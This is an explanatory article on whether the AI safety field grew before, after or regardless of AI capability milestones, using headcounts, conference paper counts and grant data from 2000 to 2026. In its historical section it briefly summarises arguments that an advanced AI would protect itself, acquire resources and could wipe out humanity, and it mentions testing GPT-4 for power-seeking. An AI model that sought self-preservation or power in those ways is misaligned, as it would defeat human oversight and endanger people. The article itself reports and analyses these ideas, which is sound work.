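# Did AI safety grow before, after or regardless of advances in AI? Organizations, researchers and grants set against capability milestones, 2000–2026

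## AI safety, the capability milestones and the question of timing

AI safety is research, policy work and organizing that aims to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Technical researchers, for example, test whether a model will help someone make a weapon, or look for ways to train systems to act as their developers intend. Other people work in policy institutes, in foundations that fund the field and, since 2023, in government bodies that examine AI models. *Timeline of AI safety*, a public online chronology, defines the field more broadly, as one "focused on reducing risks from artificial intelligence".

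AI safety is older than the current boom in AI. Its oldest organization, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was founded in July 2000 by Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. That starting point is debatable, because the institute's stated mission was at first to create a friendly, self-improving AI, and only later to reduce the risk from an unfriendly one. *Timeline of AI safety* divides the years since 2000 into three periods. Until 2012, the field consisted of a few small groups close to transhumanism, the movement for enhancing human beings through technology. From 2013 to 2022, the subject became mainstream and attracted large donors. The third period began with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and governments became involved soon after.

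That last boundary marks an event in AI, but the 2013 boundary is harder to interpret. The compilers explain it by MIRI's change of name, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and several new institutes, and leave out the breakthrough in image recognition a few months earlier. Even dividing the history into periods involves a judgment about whether AI safety grew because AI advanced.

"Growth" can mean more people, organizations, money, papers or government bodies, and these need not increase together. Money fluctuates the most. In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy institute in Washington. That grant is a spike if counted entirely in 2019, but $11 million a year if spread over the five years it covered. Donations also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. *Timeline of AI safety* links a run of gifts to MIRI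 in 2017 to cryptocurrency prices. It also ties much of the 2021 increase in the investor Jaan Tallinn's giving, which reached between $15 million and $20 million, to the price of Ethereum. Organizations can be hard to date. Redwood Research, a technical safety group, seems to have started in 2019 and only taken off in 2021, so a chart of foundings could put it in either year.

### The milestones

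A capability milestone is a dated, publicly visible advance in what AI systems can do. Ten matter most for the period since 2012.

| Date | System | What it showed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 October 2012 | AlexNet | A neural network won the ImageNet contest for recognizing objects in photographs by a wide margin. | Computer-vision researchers |
| 19 December 2013 | DeepMind's Atari player | One program learned seven video games from the pixels on the screen. | Mainly machine-learning researchers |
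| 9–15 March 2016 | AlphaGo | A program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, 4–1. | A mass audience, above all in East Asia |
| 14 February 2019 | GPT-2 | A language model wrote coherent paragraphs on almost any topic. | The technology press and language researchers |
| May–June 2020 | GPT-3 | A much larger model picked up new tasks from a few examples. | Researchers and software developers |
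| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | A chatbot answered questions in ordinary conversation, free of charge. | The general public |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | A model reached human-level scores on various professional and academic tests. | The press and a public that already knew ChatGPT |
| 12 September 2024 | o1 | An OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering did far better on mathematics and coding problems. | Researchers, developers and paying ChatGPT users |
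| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | A Chinese company came close to o1 and let anyone download the model. | The general public and, a week later, the stock market |
| From January 2025 through 2026 | Agents, such as OpenAI's Operator and Anthropic's Claude Code | Programs carried out tasks of many steps in a web browser or a body of code. | Programmers first, then businesses |

In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a program could give five labels for each photograph and made an error if none was right. According to ImageNet (2012), the organizers showed the results at a workshop in Florence on 12 October and published them in full the next day. The winners, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, had 25 minutes to present at the end of the afternoon. Their network's error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry.

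*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), a workshop paper, described a single network that received only the video image, the score and the list of possible joystick moves. With the same design and settings for every game, it outperformed all earlier methods on six of the seven games and a human expert on three. Specialists still regard learning to play directly from pixels as a major achievement (*Learning to Play*, 2026), but its importance was less obvious to non-specialists, who saw a computer playing Breakout.

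*AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) reported AlphaGo's match game by game and called the result a milestone that had come a decade earlier than many predicted. Google counted tens of millions of people watching live streams in China and 200 million page views for one hashtag on Sina Weibo, the Chinese social network. These are the company's own figures, but the scale is not in dispute. But a large audience is not the same as an effect on AI safety. *Timeline of AI safety* leaves AlphaGo out of its highlights for 2016, though it includes GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT in the highlights for their years.

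Experts and journalists can also disagree about whether a milestone has happened. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, wrote that a day after the announcement the media were amazed and concerned, while academic language researchers reacted largely negatively. These researchers thought the model was nothing special and suspected OpenAI of holding it back for publicity.

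Some milestones have no single date. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, came out in May. OpenAI (2020) opened a private test of the model to selected users on 11 June. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates the unveiling to July. By 22 September OpenAI (2020) had received tens of thousands of applications for access, but OpenAI (2021) did not drop the waiting list until 18 November 2021. In a yearly count of organizations, choosing between May and July hardly matters, but choosing between 2020 and 2021 does. Agents are even harder to date, since they arrived in a series of releases with no widely remembered launch day.

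### Visible milestones and measured progress

Researchers also track AI by running the same test on each new system, and this measured progress often looks steadier than the news does. On ImageNet, the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 15.3% in 2012 and 6.66% in 2014, and then to 4.94%, below the 5.1% researchers had recorded for a human. (The test images changed a little between the first two figures.) The 2012 drop became the famous one, although machines passed the human score only later.

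Progress in language models was also partly foreseeable to anyone who trusted that they would keep improving with size. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and GPT-3 had 175 billion, with no great change of method between them. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* recounts that the team behind GPT-3 trained eight versions of different sizes, and that average accuracy over 42 tests rose with size. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a discussion of GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and more data, and that several expected the trend to hold for much larger models. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) had already hypothesized that scores would keep rising with more data and computing power.

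Steady progress can still surprise people, because an average over many tests hides the moment when a particular task starts to work, which is what users notice. GPT-3 could learn from a few examples, an ability GPT-2 mostly lacked.

ChatGPT was a modest advance in measured ability but the biggest public event among the milestones listed. When it appeared, developers in the countries OpenAI served had already been able to use GPT-3 without a waiting list for a year. OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a "sibling" of InstructGPT, an earlier model that followed written instructions. ChatGPT was better at conversation, and it was free. A million people signed up within five days, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

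The timing of AI safety's growth depends on which signs of AI progress people follow. A researcher who follows test scores may change career in a year with no headlines, while a minister may not respond until something as prominent as ChatGPT appears. If most people in AI safety respond to test scores, their numbers should rise smoothly as the scores do, and comparing those numbers with the dates of famous milestones would wrongly suggest that the field did not respond to AI at all.

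### What laboratories know first

A milestone can also become public months after it happens. AlphaGo first beat a professional player, the European champion Fan Hui, in a match that DeepMind held behind closed doors in London on 5–9 October 2015. Silver and Hassabis (2016) announced the 5–0 score in *AlphaGo* on 27 January 2016, the week *Nature* published the paper on the system. DeepMind therefore knew about the result, which experts had expected to be at least ten years away, for three and a half months before the public did.

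The gap between training and release was longer for GPT-4. According to the *GPT-4 System Card*, OpenAI's account of the model's risks, training ended in August 2022, and testing and safety work filled the time until release. OpenAI launched the model on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*). So when OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public, it had already had the stronger GPT-4 for three months. Some people outside the company also had early access, including the Alignment Research Center, a safety nonprofit that looked for signs of power-seeking in the model.

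Laboratories delay publishing or releasing their work because tests take time, journals have their own schedules, or a company decides against release. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, written when ChatGPT appeared, DeepMind was holding back its own chatbot, Sparrow, for security reasons, and Google had LaMDA in limited testing. Some of their staff were almost certainly already familiar with the technology in ChatGPT.

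Knowing what ChatGPT could do did not enable OpenAI employees to predict how the public would respond. Some of them bet on how many users it would have in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog.

All this makes it hard to tell growth before a milestone from growth after it. Suppose a safety team had doubled its hiring in October 2022. Going by public release dates, it would have done so before ChatGPT and GPT-4. But if its leaders had already seen GPT-4, they were reacting to it. Telling these cases apart requires evidence about who knew what, and when.

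### Three answers and what each predicts

The first possible answer is that AI safety grew before advances in AI. On this view, people who expected powerful AI founded institutes and paid researchers before the systems that would make the work necessary existed, a practice known as anticipatory field-building. If this is right, the counts of organizations, researchers and grants should already be rising before a milestone, and their growth should change little when it arrives. Any acceleration should come from a change in what insiders expected, such as a forecast that moved closer. It should appear first in dedicated organizations and their grants, since insiders control those. MIRI's founding twelve years before AlexNet fits this answer well, though one small institute is weak evidence about a whole field.

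Another possibility is that AI safety grew in response to advances in AI, because each visible advance persuaded researchers, donors and officials that the dangers were closer than they had thought, and some of them then entered the field or paid others to. If so, measures of the field's growth should follow their earlier trends until a milestone and rise above them afterwards. The delay should depend on what is being counted, since a statement takes weeks, a grant months, and a new institute or a doctorate years. Widely noticed milestones should have larger effects than obscure ones, and there should be no such rise after dates without a milestone. The UK and US governments both set up AI safety institutes in 2023, the year after ChatGPT was released, which fits this explanation.

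The remaining possibility is that the field grew independently of advances in AI. Each group of researchers trains the next and a handful of donors set the budgets, so the field expands about as fast as its teachers, managers and money allow. On this view, news about AI changes what people in the field discuss more than how many of them there are. The field should then have grown by roughly the same percentage each year, including around the milestones, and any departures from that rate should coincide with changes in funding or institutions.

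Steady growth of this kind can easily look like a response to a capability milestone. A field of 400 people that grows by 25% a year adds 100 people in the first year, 125 in the second and 156 in the third. If a famous AI launch comes at the end of the second year, the next intake will be the largest yet even if the launch had no effect. The earlier trend alone would bring the field to 781 people by the end of the third year. The launch might explain any excess over that number, but a count of 790 would be weak evidence that it had an effect.

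Growth in AI safety would change little at a milestone if it came ahead of advances in AI or if it happened regardless of them, so steady growth can't distinguish the two explanations. Telling them apart requires evidence of why the field was already growing, from funders' stated reasons or from forecasts made at the time. The answer may also differ between measures, since governments may have responded to ChatGPT while organizations may have formed ahead of the advances.

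Funding data are hard to interpret after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when a response to advances in AI should be clearest. The FTX Future Fund, a charity financed by the owners of a cryptocurrency exchange, began giving to AI safety earlier that year and collapsed with the exchange in the same month as the release. Donations in 2023 therefore reflect both events.

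## How the size of the field is counted

Nobody keeps an official register of people who work on AI safety. Estimates of the field's growth come from a few people who listed organizations, sorted papers or collected grant records, and each of them drew the field's boundary in a different place. A count that is 30% too low every year still shows when the field grew, but errors that vary from year to year can distort the timing, and every series described below has at least one.

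### People and organizations

The most detailed public headcount has two versions, both by the same compiler. In the 2022 version, the total was about 400 people, with about 300 in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work such as policy. In the September 2025 version, the total was about 1,100, with about 600 in technical and 500 in non-technical work. Both versions count full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each spend half their week on AI safety count as one.

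For the 2025 version, the compiler used web searches and an AI research tool to find organizations, checked each one's team page, LinkedIn presence and publications, and then guessed its staff size intuitively. The list of technical organizations has 70 rows, each with a name, a founding year, a closing year where there is one, a research category and a single staff figure.

To draw a chart back to 2010, the compiler applied each organization's 2025 staff figure to every year since its founding, which hides how the organization grew. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 safety staff in the list and a founding year of 2010, so the chart shows 30 safety researchers there from 2010 onward. One reader who remembered the field in 2015 objected that the chart's figure of roughly 50 FTEs for that year was too high, and would have guessed 30 at most. The compiler agreed and attributed the overestimate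 to applying 2025 staff figures to earlier years.

The list counts each organization's 2025 staff from the year it was founded, which badly distorts the timing of growth. Organizations founded by the end of 2015 account for 56 people and those founded by the end of 2016 for 108, so the field seems to almost double in 2016, the year of AlphaGo. The 52 people added that year are the 2025 staff of five organizations, including OpenAI and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. The 2022 version instead assumed that each organization had grown in a straight line from nothing to its size at the time, which put the whole field at fewer than 50 people in 2016. For 2020 the rows add up to 154, while a Vox article put the number of full-time technical researchers that year at about 50. The yearly staff figures therefore can't show when people joined the field, which leaves only the 2022 and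 2025 totals to compare. ChatGPT, GPT-4, o1 and DeepSeek R1 were all released between those two counts.

The technical total for 2022 included about 80 people outside the listed organizations, such as independent researchers, other academics and participants in training programs. The 2025 list has no row for them, so the rise from 300 to 600 probably understates the growth in technical staff.

The bias runs the other way in the non-technical count. In 2022 the compiler counted people whose work aimed to reduce existential risk (human extinction or a comparable catastrophe), and cut the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge to 4 people after a reader complained. The Centre has 25 in the 2025 version, though someone who works there commented that maybe a quarter of its research bears on the governance of highly advanced AI. The 2025 list also includes the Ada Lovelace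 Institute and the AI Now Institute, with 15 people each, although both deal with many other questions about AI. Organizations founded before 2022 account for about 250 of the 489 non-technical staff in 2025, compared with 100 for the entire non-technical field in 2022. Some of them must have hired, but broader inclusion criteria probably explain much of the difference. The fivefold rise in non-technical staff is therefore not a reliable measure of the response to ChatGPT.

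Readers of the 2025 version had other complaints. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI said the center had about 18 technical staff, not the 10 listed. The researcher also pointed out that many academics work on AI safety outside organizations that use the label, that Chinese groups were largely missing, and that the total would be better described as the number of people working at AI safety organizations. The compiler accepted this last point. Another reader noticed that the 2025 version had more than doubled the 2016 figure, and suggested that the present total might be 50–100% too low if the compiler kept finding people who had been in the field for years. But much of the 2016 revision came from the new assumption about staff, which weakens that inference. Apart Research, which runs research sprints, appears twice, once with 10 people and once with 40, which the compiler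 called a mistake. For comparison, 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, estimated that 300 people were working to reduce existential risk from AI in 2022, with a 90% range from 100 to 1,500.

The founding years in the list are more useful for timing. With Apart Research counted once, the list has 69 entries, with one each for 2000, 2005, 2010, 2011 and 2014 and the rest from 2016 onwards. However, only three entries have a closing year, because someone searching the web in 2025 will rarely come across a group that closed in 2017, so the list probably undercounts groups from the early years and overstates the growth. About fifteen entries are a single researcher or one professor's group, and a professor's move into AI safety has no exact founding date.

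Some of the founding years can also be disputed. The list dates METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, to 2023, though it started in 2022 as ARC Evals. Moving it would change the count from 14 foundings in 2022 and 10 in 2023 to 15 and 9. The list dates OpenAI to 2016, though its founders announced it in December 2015. The yearly counts are so small that a couple of such corrections can create or remove a peak.

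### Papers at conferences

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences. One team took all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three leading ones, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. It used a language model to sort them by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The safety class contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2%. The yearly number of safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of accepted papers) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%), not yet including NeurIPS 2026.

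Unlike the headcount, this three-conference count has a fixed rule and a known denominator. But the team describes the line between safety and neighboring topics, such as explainability or false statements by chatbots, as fuzzy. The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, laboratory reports and blog posts, where a large part of AI safety research appears. It includes only 9 papers in eight years on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. The early numbers are so small that a few misclassified papers would change the growth rate. The count nearly tripled from 9 papers in 2019 to 26 in 2020, an increase of 17 papers.

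The team also searched the full texts for links to known safety organizations, training programs and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve had one, or about 16%. The search missed perhaps a tenth of the links, far too few to explain the drop. Most of the growth in published papers therefore came from researchers outside the organizations that the headcount covers, so the paper count and the headcount could well respond to different things.

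*Whose Safety?* (Silva 2026), a study of how AI safety treats racial harm, covered more conferences over a shorter period. It used 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025 at ten conferences, four in machine learning, three in natural language processing and three devoted to ethics. A cheap language model first screened all the papers, with instructions to keep doubtful ones, and kept 3,172 as possible safety papers. A second model then judged how central safety was to each of these and confirmed 2,182. There were 34 confirmed papers in 2020, 126 in 2021 and 2022 combined, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025.

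Silva checked the labels by having a third model, from another company, label samples of the papers. The models agreed on 98% of papers in the first stage and 85% in the second, but the second stage's Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect), was only 0.46. One of the study's authors then read the 34 papers on which the models disagreed in the second stage and agreed with the original label on 29. The confirmed totals are therefore somewhat uncertain. The timing of the growth is more certain, because the screened and confirmed shares rise in parallel, about 1.5 to 2 percentage points apart.

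The two counts give almost the same share of safety papers among accepted papers. Both give 1.5% in 2023. The three-conference count gives 4.2% in 2024 and 6.1% in 2025, and Silva's gives 4.0% and 6.4%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supply 59% of Silva's papers, and both projects used models from DeepSeek and sorted papers into nearly identical classes. They may also have picked different papers for the early years. Work on resisting deliberate attacks was the largest topic in the three-conference count from 2020 to 2022, whereas Silva found that more than half of the 2020 safety papers were about how models work internally.

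### The Research Almanac's broader definition

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, uses a much wider definition in its Research Almanac, a public site with statistics on AI research. It defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do what their makers intend in real use, with few harmful side effects. This covers alignment with human values, robustness to unusual or malicious inputs, explainability, bias, and the testing of AI systems wherever people use them.

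ETO's definition excludes research agendas and most policy research. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with defining the field's technical agenda. Under these rules, *Concrete Problems* would ordinarily not count as AI safety research.

To apply the definition to millions of articles, ETO had staff label a sample by hand. It then wrote simple rules, mostly based on keywords, and kept those that were right at least 74% of the time when they flagged an article. It trained a classifier on the labels these rules produced. The rules also used publication year. If a recent date counted toward labeling an article as safety research, the classifier would find more safety research in recent years even if researchers weren't writing more of it.

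The first edition, ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, counted about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. According to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024), the yearly number rose 315% over those years, from around 1,800 to over 7,000. The next edition, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, counted about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, with an especially big jump in 2023. The Almanac leaves out articles published only in Chinese, and ETO warns that the classifier produces false positives and that the numbers are estimates.

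### Preprints and events

Researchers often post a paper on arXiv, a public repository, months before a conference or journal publishes it. A project from July 2026 searched arXiv titles and abstracts for a set of phrases specific to AI safety and counted each matching paper once, by its submission date. The search found 351 papers from 2021, 427 from 2022, 890 from 2023, 2,191 from 2024 and 3,813 from 2025.

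Counting each paper once matters because one paper can match several topic searches. The same project had also counted papers by topic, and those counts added up to far more than the actual number of papers. Dropping the bare word "interpretability" from one search cut its result severalfold, since the word is used throughout machine learning.

Even the cleaned-up count depends on the words papers use. Research often begins years before it has a settled name, so a phrase search tends to date a topic too late. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized decision-makers, goes back to MIRI's work in 2013, but the project's search for it found almost nothing before 2024. The count can also be too high if authors whose work hasn't changed start using safety phrases once those phrases become fashionable.

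The same project built a table of 323 dated events from 2005 to June 2026: foundings, papers, grants and public statements by 129 people and organizations. Excluding grants, it lists 5 events for 2005–2012 and 82 for 2024 to mid-2026. Its compiler warns against reading this as explosive growth, because the number of events reflects how much the project recorded. The compiler went back over announcements, laws and laboratory reports several times for the recent years, while the entries for the early years rest mostly on other people's retrospectives.

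The table does not independently support the headcount either. Both show a record in 2024, with 24 foundings in the table and 15 technical organizations in the headcount. But the compiler of the events took the new organizations from an analysis of the field's growth that matches the headcount, so the two records probably reflect the same observation. The table and the headcount do differ over what counts as a beginning. MIRI enters the table in 2005, when it turned to the risks of AI, and the headcount in 2000.

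### Grants

The largest database of AI safety grants contains $2.8 billion in over 4,500 grants, from more than 700 funders to more than 1,800 recipients, going back to 2003. Its makers built it to show who funds what. They collect most records automatically from funders' own lists and add rough estimates, marked as such, where an amount isn't public. The database also contains grants for animal welfare because two of its main sources, including Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), publish all their grants together. A yearly total for AI safety has to exclude the animal welfare grants.

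The July 2026 project reached a much smaller total, $764 million in 79 grants, and missing records are only one of several reasons for the gap. Adding up Open Philanthropy's individual grants in the project's data gives $177 million, while using its annual totals gives $304 million. The FTX Future Fund's named AI safety grants in 2022 come to $18.7 million, but an estimate of all its giving to the field that year is about $32 million. The total also excludes $268 million invested in safety startups, some of which mainly sell security software, because investors expect a return.

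Money is even harder to date, partly because some sums cover several years, as with the grant that started the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The project counted several government budgets in full in the year they were announced, including Canada's CAD 50 million over five years for an AI safety institute, so public money seems to jump in those years. Giving in the latest years is undercounted, because by mid-2026 Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller charity, had not published their totals for 2025. A chart of annual totals therefore seems to show giving to AI safety coming to a halt.

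### The series year by year

The table puts the series with usable yearly figures side by side. A dash means there is no figure for that year.

| Year | Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Share of papers accepted there | Safety papers at ten conferences (Silva) | Safety papers on arXiv | Technical organizations founded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | – | – | – | 5 |
| 2017 | – | – | – | – | 1 |
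| 2018 | – | – | – | – | 2 |
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% | – | – | 0 |
| 2020 | 26 | 0.7% | 34 | – | 3 |
| 2021 | 31 | 0.7% | – | 351 | 9 |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% | – | 427 | 14 |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% | 160 | 890 | 10 |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% | 580 | 2,191 | 15 |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% | 1,282 | 3,813 | 5 (to September) |
| 2026 | 999 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | – | – | – |

A given year doesn't mean the same thing in every column. ICLR meets in the spring and takes submissions the previous autumn, so its 2023 papers were already written when ChatGPT came out. The arXiv column follows the work more closely. It more than doubles in 2023, while the steepest rise at the conferences comes in 2024. Founding years also lag, because people usually decide to start an organization some time before it has a name and a website.

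### How the definition changes the date

Suppose a laboratory published a paper in 2019 on protecting an image-recognition program against doctored photographs, and another in 2024 on protecting a chatbot against doctored prompts. ETO counts both as AI safety because its definition includes robustness. Silva counts only the second, because the study's rules classify robustness as a reliability question for narrow image models and as a safety question for large language models. The laboratory therefore entered the field in 2019 by ETO's definition and in 2024 by Silva's, though it worked on much the same problem throughout.

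The two counts also give different totals. By ETO's definition, the yearly literature had already quadrupled to over 7,000 articles by 2022, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. The three-conference count had reached only 48 papers in 2022, and just 114 of its 2,328 papers, about 5%, date from that year or earlier. People who think AI safety grew before or regardless of the milestones can cite the first series, and people who think it responded to ChatGPT can cite the second.

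The early growth in ETO's count is poor evidence that people built the field in anticipation of advances in AI. The notable clusters ETO lists include algorithmic fairness, gender bias and explainable machine learning, which are mostly concerns about systems already in use. The narrow counts are biased the other way. Hardly anyone could study attacks on chatbots before chatbots were common, so a definition tied to highly capable models will show little growth until such models exist.

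Researchers can differ widely on what counts as safety even when they study papers from the same conferences. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model judge the matches. Silva found 1,882 of their safety papers in the ten-conference collection and classified only 27% of them as safety. Another 31% went to reliability and 32% to general machine learning, partly because "safety" can have an unrelated technical meaning. Silva's classification matched theirs for 81% of the papers they had labeled as ethics, so the disagreement is mainly over the word "safety".

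The tie to language models can't explain all of the late growth in the narrow counts. Silva's rules include research on how models work internally even when it uses toy models, so papers on this topic could be counted before chatbots arrived. They made up 56% of the 34 safety papers in 2020, or about 19, and 33% of the 1,282 in 2025, or about 417. Their number grew 22-fold while the total number of papers at these conferences roughly tripled.

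## The case that growth came before the milestones

The main arguments about dangerous AI were already in print when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in October 2012. By then the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) was twelve years old and had the support of a few wealthy donors. AlexNet was the first widely noticed success of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and every later milestone depends on that method. The institute's founders and first donors therefore can't have been reacting to deep learning. People who make this case are often answering the charge that talk of human extinction is marketing by AI companies, and they reply that the worry is older than the companies.

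### The arguments and the first institutes

The mathematician I. J. Good put forward the central idea in the 1960s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1966) wrote that human survival depended on the early building of an ultraintelligent machine, one that outdid people at every intellectual task. Such a machine would also be better than people at designing machines, so it could design a better one, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Writers usually date the paper to 1965, but *Good 1964*, a blog post by flyingpenguin, quotes Good's note that he finished a first draft in April 1963, almost fifty years before AlexNet.

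I. J. Good mentioned control only as a proviso, and he wanted the ultraintelligent machine built soon. No one founded an organization based on his idea for decades. *Timeline of AI safety* lists only publications and works of fiction before the founding of the Singularity Institute.

The institute planned to build the AI itself, with money from two of its founders. Safety was part of the plan early on. Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) describes, over some 280 pages, how to design an AI that would stay on good terms with humanity. But he later said that at the time he thought people should build a friendly AI as a precaution, because he did not know whether an unfriendly superintelligence was even possible.

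In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky traced his change of mind to a science-fiction story he was trying to write about a device that forced the future into a particular outcome without any thinking. He compared the device with human intelligence and natural selection, and concluded that all three squeeze the future into a narrow range of possibilities. On this view, an intelligent machine would pursue whatever goal its makers had given it, and its intelligence would not make that goal good. He then concluded that the AI he had designed in 1997 would have wiped out the human species. No actual AI system plays a part in this account. Yudkowsky was unsure of the year, but placed the change after a paper he was writing in 2002. One reader remembered it as about a year earlier.

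The institute turned to risk more gradually. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and that year Yudkowsky contributed to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008. The institute's official mission did not mention safety until May 2007, and in 2008 it was still supporting OpenCog, a project to build a general AI. So 2005, the usual date for its turn to AI risk, is roughly the middle of a change that took several years.

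The Future of Humanity Institute also opened at Oxford University in 2005, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI had introduced the example of a machine that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently advanced AI would tend to protect itself and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve almost any goal. Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks* appeared the same year.

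These arguments apply to any sufficiently capable system, whatever its design. People could find them convincing without seeing a demonstration, which is the best reason to think the field could grow without milestones. But most AI researchers who encountered the arguments at this stage were not convinced.

Some of the most prominent AI researchers had considered AI's long-term effects by 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) describes a group that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the main professional society for AI researchers, convened in 2008. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng, Tom Dietterich and Oren Etzioni. One team studied near-term concerns, another speculative long-term outcomes, and a third law and ethics.

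The panel was broadly skeptical of an intelligence explosion and of any large-scale loss of control. It suggested telling the public that such outcomes were unlikely, but also saw value in more research on understanding and verifying the behavior of complex systems. Among its members, Dietterich and the two chairs later signed the January 2015 open letter calling for research on keeping AI beneficial, while Etzioni wrote an article in 2016 denying that experts saw superintelligence as a threat.

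Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, traced Stanford University's long-term study of AI and society back to the panel. This is evidence that a 2014 institution had roots in 2008. But the panel's subject was the social effects of advances in machine intelligence, so although it came before deep learning, it was partly a response to the progress AI had made by 2008.

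### Jaan Tallinn's route to DeepMind

Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype, is the best-documented example of someone who took up AI safety before the milestones. He told his story in a January 2015 talk at a conference in Puerto Rico, and the nonprofit that organized it, the Future of Life Institute, published the text.

Tallinn came across Yudkowsky's writings in 2007 or 2008, and in March 2009 the two met for four hours in California. Tallinn left convinced that Yudkowsky's main argument, that advanced AI would turn out badly by default, was strong enough to take seriously. He said that programmers learn to trust logic, so he took a logical argument seriously whoever made it. The investor Peter Thiel was already the Singularity Institute's biggest donor, but almost no other influential people paid attention.

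Tallinn thought he could help in two ways, the first of which was to lend the argument his reputation. He gave talks and persuaded the philosopher Huw Price that the issue was urgent. In a January 2013 newspaper article, Price recalled sharing a taxi in Copenhagen "the summer before last" (2011) with Tallinn, who thought AI was as likely to kill him as cancer or heart disease. Price introduced Tallinn to the astronomer Martin Rees, and the three proposed the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. Tallinn joked that the center's main contribution was to give an answer when anyone asked who said existential risks mattered. *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future*, which announced the center, began with Good's paper.

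Tallinn's other approach was to talk to AI companies. In early 2011 he walked up to Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, after hearing him present his research at a conference. The conversation eventually led Tallinn to invest in the company and join its board. He later did the same on a smaller scale with Vicarious, another AI start-up. He called this approach "invest-to-be-heard" because owning part of a company let him spend time in its kitchen and talk about AI safety to anyone who would listen.

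Every step that Tallinn dated came before AlexNet except the Cambridge center, which the three proposed in 2012 and launched in July 2013. A chart of launch dates would put the center nine months after AlexNet, but the conversation that led to it took place more than a year before AlexNet. Tallinn did react to one milestone, DeepMind's Atari program, which had learned to win Breakout by sending the ball behind the wall of bricks. When Hassabis showed him a video of it over lunch, he marveled, but also thought he was watching a toy version of how an AI disaster would begin. He was already an investor by then, so the video can't be why he became involved.

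Still, Tallinn is one person, telling his own story to an audience he hoped to persuade. We don't hear from people who read Yudkowsky in 2008 and did nothing. Tallinn's story shows that arguments alone could move a rich programmer to act, but not how often they did.

### Did concern about safety help produce the milestones?

Some people make the stronger claim that worry about dangerous AI came first and then helped cause the advances. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic produced eight of the ten milestones since 2012 in the table near the start, all except AlexNet and DeepSeek R1. If people who feared AI had a large part in founding or funding those three companies, and the companies reached the milestones sooner than others would have, then AI safety was partly responsible for the advances that supposedly made it grow.

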